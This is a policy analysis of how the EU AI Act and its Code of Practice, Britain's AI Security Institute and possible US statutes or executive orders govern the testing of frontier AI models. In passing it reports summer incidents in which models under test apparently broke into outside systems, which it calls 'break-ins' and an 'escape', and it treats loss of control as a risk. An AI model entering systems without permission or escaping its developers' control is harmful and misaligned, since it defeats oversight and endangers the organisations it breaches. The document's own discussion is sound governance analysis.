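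The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with $36.5 billion in revenue, like the one in the S. 2938 example, could owe about $1.1 billion. The minimum fine in S. 2938 would take three years to accumulate to that sum. A developer can be fined for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation even if its model turns out to be safe.

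### How the Code of Practice fills in the criteria

Developers cannot work out exactly what they must do from the terms "state of the art" and "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is much more specific. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The table shows how the process applies to one model.

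| Stage | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | Adopt a safety framework |
| During development | Run lighter tests at trigger points that the company sets in advance, such as an amount of training computation |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment and decide whether each risk is acceptable |
| By release | Send the AI Office a report on the model, or an interim report if the full one will be up to 15 working days late |
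| After release | Monitor the model and update the report if something materially undermines the case that its risks are acceptable |
| Every six months | Update the report on its most capable models, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed |
| Every year | Review the framework |

If a company deliberately makes a change that would undermine the safety case, it must update its report before releasing the changed version. The Code combines event triggers with a fixed interval, much as the FRONTIER Act would. Under the Code, however, the developer writes the report itself, whereas the bill would use licensed assessors.

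The Code requires outside evaluators to test the model as well, which the Act does not. A company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the company has searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while few such evaluators exist, though it gives companies little reason to help train more.

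The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day deadline even though nobody was hurt, but it might not count as an incident under the American state laws.

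The Code still doesn't set a common pass mark. Each signatory divides risk into measurable tiers, chooses the tier it will not exceed, adds a safety margin and explains its reasoning. Company A and Company B, from the example on state laws, could keep their thresholds of 20% and 40%, but in the EU Company B would have to justify 40% to a regulator that can investigate and fine it.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argued that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because developers still partly decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. Lena proposed that companies disclose these decisions under a public taxonomy, which would not tell them how to decide. This would at least let outsiders see when two companies had decided differently.

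### Who signed and what they gained

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it meets its duties under the Act, and the Commission concentrates on whether the company is following the Code. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing gives no immunity, and a company that doesn't sign has the same duties. It has to show that it meets them in some other way, and can expect more questions.

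### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions of a developer's safety work, as the Commission's first tool of choice. Formal powers are for cases where these dialogues fail. Before August 2026, the Commission had few tools other than these dialogues. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June.

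The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

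The summer's hacking incidents became the Act's first real test in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. On October 9 the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control.

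The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced a fine or an evaluation of its own under the Act, so nobody outside it knows how well its power to test models works.

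The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 gives that view some support, since it requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale.

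One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read them as requiring a company that sells a model to be able to show that it assessed the risks of developing it, including the risk of escape. A model the company never sold might then remain outside the Act. The Code's signatories promised to assess risks throughout development, but the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. If the companies' reading is accepted, the EU will have weak control over models at the stage when the summer's break-ins happened, as would the US under most of the American proposals.

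The AI Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Britain's testing by agreement

Britain has the opposite problem, because AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no power to demand access to a model. It still has good access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July that the institute already received recent core models before release from developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

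In an earlier reply to a parliamentary committee, the Labour government agreed that Britain needed a law specifically on AI, but the country still has none. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the government also said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It planned to establish AISI in law as well, to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers.

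In the latest official statement of Britain's position, a speech on October 12 published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and added that the government would not look to law alone. He did not commit to compulsory testing in that passage. A few days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

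Members of Parliament are pressing for more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims or halt a release. It praised AISI but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last of these matters most in practice, because AISI can get a model early and find a serious problem but still be unable to stop the company from releasing it.

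### Could compulsion cost testers their access?

The main argument against giving AISI legal powers is that AISI would lose the trust that makes its tests good. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator because this would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body.

The worry is plausible. A developer required to hand over its model can still keep quiet about odd behavior its engineers have noticed. If the tester could fine the company for what it found, the company's lawyers would want to approve every answer, and the tester might receive only what the law required.

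Europe's long wait for Mythos doesn't clearly support this. A company has reason to be wary of an office that will soon be able to fine it, but Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as doubts about how securely a small new office could handle the model. The Commission also had no power to compel access at the time, so the delay is at least as good an argument for having such a power.

The August requests suggest the opposite. The Commission left out developers with whom it was already in close dialogue, which gave companies a reason to cooperate before it used its powers. Four months is too short to tell whether companies will become less candid, particularly as the Commission has not yet punished anyone.

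The argument is also stronger against letting the tester punish companies than against compulsory access. Britain already separates these powers in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel airlines to hand over evidence, but its job is to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, and a different body regulates the airlines. AISI could have a legal right to obtain models while a separate regulator decided what to do about the results. Companies would still worry about what AISI passed on, so the law would need to specify when AISI must report a finding to the regulator. AISI should report an imminent danger at once, but it usually need not pass on an engineer's candid remark about a failed experiment.

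### Duties in the statute, details in the Code

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations that lasted until 2024. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, and the Code sets out how. If legislators had written the tests into the Act itself, developers might now be using benchmarks designed for chatbots to show that their agents are safe. The experts wrote the Code in less than a year, and the AI Office can have it revised without amending the Act.

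The Tony Blair Institute recommends a similar division for Britain, in which a flexible law would leave most thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to a competent authority.

This arrangement lets officials weaken the document as quickly as they can improve it, perhaps under pressure from the companies it covers. The EU's version has a further weakness, because the Code lets each developer set the most important number, the level of risk that is too high. If Congress left the details to NIST in the same way, it could keep updates quick and avoid some of the danger by requiring NIST to set a minimum threshold for each risk named in the law and to publish its reasons whenever it changed a threshold.

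## What a statute can do that an executive order cannot, and the reverse

The EU's system starts with a law that binds developers. An American president who wants models tested can ask Congress for such a law or use powers that Congress granted earlier for other purposes. Using existing powers is much faster, but each one covers only part of what a testing program needs.

### The power to compel

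| Existing power | What officials can demand | Where it stops short of general testing |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information | Reports, records and inspections | Does not let officials hold back a release |
| Defense Production Act: priorities | That a company fill government orders first | Secures supplies for the government, but does not keep a product from others |
| Export controls | A licence before technology goes to a foreigner | Covers foreign access only, and remote use of a model may not count as an export |
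| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | An end to dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Needs a declared emergency, and exempts "informational materials" |

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that a president who used the Defense Production Act to approve or refuse models would run too high a risk of losing in court. The act exists to secure supplies, whereas a safety rule restricts them. For example, officials can control the general distribution of a material under the act only if it is scarce, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them endlessly.

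The act's information power is more promising. It covers inspections of a company's property as well as its records, so a president could argue that querying a model is an inspection. But the inspection would have to serve the act's purposes, and a bad result would not give anyone the authority to stop the model's release.

Export law is stronger because a company needs permission before it acts. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it applies most clearly to model weights. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, who may include the researchers needed to fix the problem. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests members doubted that existing law covered such use.

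Commerce could make a test a condition of an export licence, but a developer that served only Americans would not need a licence. Open-weight models may not require one either, since the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

According to that essay, IEEPA is an even weaker basis than export law for restricting a model. The act exempts informational materials such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably belong in that category. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in February 2026, when it held that the emergency power to regulate imports did not include the power to impose tariffs.

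None of these powers lets an official require every developer of a powerful model to submit it for testing and wait for the result, but Congress could impose that duty with a short statute.

### Durability

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, as happened to Biden's order on AI after less than fifteen months, but repealing a statute takes another act of Congress.

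Agency rules are harder to undo than executive orders but easier to undo than statutes. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not properly explained the reversal. An agency that wanted to abandon a rule on AI testing would also have to give reasons that fit the evidence. Export controls, such as the Biden-era rule on model weights that the Commerce Department dropped in 2025, lack this protection.

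Statutes can also expire. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that Congress later restored them until January 30, 2026, and then extended them to September 30 of that year. A few provisions are permanent, but not the information-gathering power that Biden used, so a reporting duty based on it would have lapsed too.

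A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act (DPA) for five years. The bill would also let the president use the act's priorities power only in a declared emergency or disaster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A president who builds a testing program on an old statute therefore risks Congress changing that statute for unrelated reasons.

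A hostile administration can leave even a permanent law unenforced. Congress can make this harder by giving the agency firm deadlines, which courts can order it to meet, and by letting state attorneys general enforce the law too.

### Speed

Presidents can act within hours when a statute already gives them the power, as the June export controls showed. An order that only instructs agencies takes longer. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the testing framework, and they finished on time.

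A new statute usually needs rules before companies know exactly what to do. Mark and Scher set out the steps for an important rule:

1. The agency drafts the rule, and the White House budget office reviews the draft for up to 90 days.
2. The public has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule.
3. The agency considers the comments and writes the final rule.
4. The budget office reviews the final rule for up to 90 days.

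If both reviews took the full 90 days, the process would take 240 days with a 60-day public comment period and 360 days with a 180-day one, not counting time for drafting or for answering comments. Both totals exceed the 180 days the FRONTIER Act would allow, although the budget office often finishes its reviews in a few weeks.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in March 2022, shows the risk of making a statutory duty wait for an agency rule. It requires companies that run essential services to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But the duty starts only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency finishes a rule defining which companies and incidents the law covers.

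In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule that would make a cyber incident reportable if it met any one of four tests, such as a "substantial" loss of confidentiality or a "significant" disruption of operations, as Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) explains. Companies objected that the rule would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

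CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. It planned more public meetings for spring 2026, but a lapse in its funding delayed them (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The final rule reached the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). More than four and a half years after CIRCIA passed, only civilian federal agencies had to report incidents.

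Fatima Faisal Khan, in her markup of OpenAI's blueprint, cited this law as a warning about the term "critical safety incident". The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because it does not define "loss of control" and leaves the meaning of a "substantial" change to a model partly to later rules.

Congress could avoid much of the delay by including a rough definition in the statute, to apply until the agency replaces it. For example, the statute could require developers to report any case in which a model enters another organisation's computer system without permission. This definition would miss some serious incidents, but reporting could start the day the law took effect.

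An executive order doesn't always avoid the delay either, since Biden's Commerce Department never finished its rule on quarterly reports.

### Challenges in court

A company harmed by an agency's decision can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It can argue that the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily. A court that agrees can cancel the decision.

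Congress exempted most export-control decisions from this system. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), removes the duty to consult the public and the ordinary right to judicial review, with narrow exceptions. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, wrote that licensing decisions under an earlier export law with a similar exemption were "final and unreviewable".

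A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the statute. The second claim rarely succeeds, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the Anthropic controls on June 23, but the government lifted them a week later, so it can argue that there is nothing left to decide.

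Two other Supreme Court decisions matter for any law on testing. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a "major question", meaning one of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approving AI models would count as a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024.

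These decisions make vague mandates risky. For example, a court would probably not let the Energy Secretary read a waiting period into the duty to "participate" in testing under S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

Congress can avoid this by expressly leaving the tests to an agency. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would then check mainly that the agency stays within its limits and reasons sensibly. The U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act takes this approach by telling the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification". The power to stop a model needs especially explicit wording, because courts will be most skeptical of it.

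A law that let a private auditor's verdict alone keep a model off the market would be legally riskier than one in which an official made the decision after reading the auditor's report. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company did much of the work, partly because a federal agency kept control of the decisions.

### Openness and political pressure

Commerce's private export letters can leave a company's customers unsure why some have access to a model and others don't. Lutnick's letter in late June restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. No published criterion explained why other organisations were left off.

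Private orders also make unequal treatment hard to detect. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities. There may have been a good technical reason, but a competitor or a judge could not check it. Ordinary administrative law requires an agency to explain why it treats similar companies differently.

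Informal pressure is even harder to challenge because there may be no order to contest. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described an earlier White House intervention over Mythos in which officials had no specific authority to block the model. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have risked further damage to its already poor relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

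Officials may resort to pressure partly because they lack milder legal powers. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argued that the United States has no proportionate remedies when testers find a problem. A statute could let officials first require a fix, then limit who can use the model, and suspend it only if neither worked. A company facing a modest, reviewable order would also have less reason to accept a private deal.

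The public also needs protection from such deals. If a developer agreed to give an agency free use of a model and officials then ignored a poor safety result, nobody else could object unless one side disclosed it. A statute could require the agency to publish its agreements and a summary of every completed test, with reasons for anything it withheld.

But a statute can also protect secrecy, as S. 2938 and the Young bill would. A president could order more openness than either bill requires. Legislation protects the public better than an executive order only if it requires disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties are much stronger than those in S. 2938.

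### What only an appropriation can provide

The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so an executive order cannot raise CAISI's $10 million budget. A president can still borrow staff from other agencies, move some existing funds within limits that Congress sets, and tell CAISI to test twice as many models.

A testing law would not necessarily increase CAISI's funding. Bills that name a sum usually only authorize the spending, and Congress must then provide the money in a separate appropriations law. Congress could therefore require CAISI to test every frontier model and authorize $100 million for the work, but appropriate only $10 million.

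If Congress created a testing program while a stopgap funding law was in force, the program might have to wait for a full budget unless Congress made an exception for it. Stopgaps normally pay for existing work. The previous year's stopgap, *Public Law 119-37* (U.S. Congress, 2025), provided money for "continuing projects or activities". *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that federal agencies were again running on a stopgap, which held them at fiscal 2026 funding levels until December 11.

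Fees could provide steadier money, but an agency generally needs Congress's permission to charge companies and keep the proceeds. Congress could also appropriate several years' funding at once, which would help CAISI hire people who do not want their jobs to depend on the next budget dispute. A later Congress could still cut the money or forbid the agency to spend it on enforcement, either of which would take less effort than repealing the law.

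### Free speech

Developers could argue that a law requiring approval before release restricts speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether a model is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court and then a federal appeals panel agreed that his source code was protected speech, because people use code to explain ideas. The appeals court later withdrew the ruling, so other courts do not have to follow it.

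Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write to train models, but probably not the weights, because people don't communicate by reading billions of numbers. They also expect courts to give a model's output some protection as the user's speech. Congress should therefore assume a licensing law will face a challenge.

A licensing law that affects speech can survive a constitutional challenge if it has the safeguards that courts have required in cases such as film censorship: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. Most of these are good policy anyway, but the duty to justify a refusal is a problem for bills like the MONITOR Act. If releasing a model counts as speech, a court might require the regulator to prove that the model is dangerous, rather than the developer to prove that it is safe. The emergency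 orders in the FRONTIER Act fit this duty better, because the developer can release its model unless the government finds a reason to stop it.

The government replies that testers examine what a model does rather than which opinions it expresses. Whether an agent breaks into a server has little to do with free speech, and courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. Biology tests are harder to defend this way because the dangerous output is text. But in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, and it did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help the government more with biological weapons than with loss of control, which some judges may consider too speculative.

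The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, including through laws that require companies to publish reports. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined terms such as hate speech and extremism, because the judges thought it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish test scores or the date of a break-in is legally much safer than a duty to explain why a level of risk is "acceptable", which asks for an opinion rather than facts. Congress could reduce the problem by having companies send their reasoning to the regulator in confidence and publish only the facts.

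### Trade secrets

A developer's weights and training methods may be worth billions. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for taking them. Monsanto had submitted research to get permission to sell its pesticides, and the government later wanted to disclose some of that research and use it when considering competitors' applications.

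Monsanto's claim depended largely on what the law promised when it submitted its data. It could seek compensation for data submitted while the law guaranteed secrecy, but not for data submitted after Congress changed the law, because by then it knew the terms and chose to submit the data anyway. A testing law should likewise state in advance what the government may do with a company's material. Otherwise, a developer that handed over its weights under a confidentiality agreement might have a good claim if officials later shared them.

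Congress cannot make companies disclose everything just by giving them notice. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. The judges were not convinced that permission to sell cigarettes was a fair exchange for losing the secrecy of those ingredients.

Compulsory testing is easier to defend than compulsory publication because a secret can keep its value after an official has seen it. Federal employees already commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority. A statute could also require testers to work on the company's own computers where possible, so that the government never holds a copy of the weights.

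The greater danger in practice may be that companies label too much information secret. Khan warned that OpenAI's proposed exceptions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information could cover almost anything. She suggested that companies file a complete version with the regulator and that someone other than the company settle disputes about what the public may see. This would protect real secrets without letting a developer remove a test result because it is embarrassing.

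### Duties in the statute, tests by the agency

Congress can combine a statute's authority with some of the executive's speed by setting the lasting duties in law and letting an agency update the tests, much as the EU does with its AI Act and Code of Practice. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this pattern, with rules on safety frameworks that the Under Secretary would review at least once a year.

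Ordinary rulemaking is too slow for some updates, but as Khan pointed out, its public consultation makes it harder for companies to capture the agency. Consultation also gives companies time to prepare.

Drug law lets the government ban a dangerous new drug after 30 days' notice, but the ban expires after two years, or three if extended, unless officials complete the full procedure for a permanent ban. An AI agency could similarly introduce an urgent test within 30 days, and the test would lapse after a year unless the agency took comments and made it permanent.

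Congress can also prepare for an agency that misses its deadlines. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for treating hazardous waste, and barred companies from burying untreated waste if the standards were late. This gave industry a reason to want the standards finished. An AI law could apply a simple, strict test until the agency produced a better one. This would probably work better than another deadline with no consequence for missing it, like the one in the cyber reporting law.

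An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a law, which is attractive when a computing threshold could be out of date in three years. It also makes the law easier to end, because opponents only have to block a vote on renewal. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats had only a temporary extension, until December 11, 2026, and industry groups wanted it extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

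It would be safer to put expiry dates only on particular numbers and methods and let the basic duties continue. If the duties did expire, any preemption of state law should end on the same day.

Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act would do little about informal pressure to delay or limit a release. Congress could require officials to put any such request in writing and report it to the relevant committees within a few days. It could also forbid agencies from withholding contracts or licences to punish a refusal.

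A company would still struggle to prove why it had lost a contract. But a written record would help, and officials might be more careful if they knew that Congress would read their request. In a 2024 case about the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials cannot use threats against private companies to suppress someone else's speech. That protection might not extend to a request based on a model's hacking ability, so Congress would have to provide protection by statute.

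### The case for leaving testing with the executive

Under executive direction, agencies can try a testing method for a few months and drop it if it fails. This flexibility is useful because nobody yet knows which tests best predict real harm, and Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. A 1986 electronic privacy law gave weaker protection to emails more than 180 days old, when few people kept messages that long. Congress still has not removed the distinction, although a court ruling and the government's own practice have left it with little effect. A testing law based on today's models could become outdated even faster.

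The executive has the secret intelligence needed to judge some threats and can act on it before the facts can be discussed in a public hearing. It can also reverse a decision within weeks, as it did with Anthropic's models, whereas Congress might need months to amend a law.

People who favor strict regulation also have a political reason to be wary of a statute. An executive order cannot by itself override state law, but a federal statute passed in 2027 probably would, because Republicans are likely to demand preemption. If the federal duties were weak, developers might face less regulation than they do under the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

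These are good reasons to let officials choose the tests and handle emergencies, but a statute can leave both to them. They are much weaker reasons to omit a duty to provide access, a right to appeal, or a reliable budget, since none of these depends on knowing which benchmark is best. A bad preemption clause is a reason to reject a particular bill rather than legislation in general. The executive's current approach works worst with a developer that refuses to cooperate, which may be the one that most needs testing.

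The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recommends that the administration start with executive measures while Congress works on a solution that would bind later presidents. Within weeks, the White House could publish its framework, promise written reasons for any restriction, and name an official outside the reviewing agencies to hear complaints, though the next president could withdraw these measures on the first day in office.
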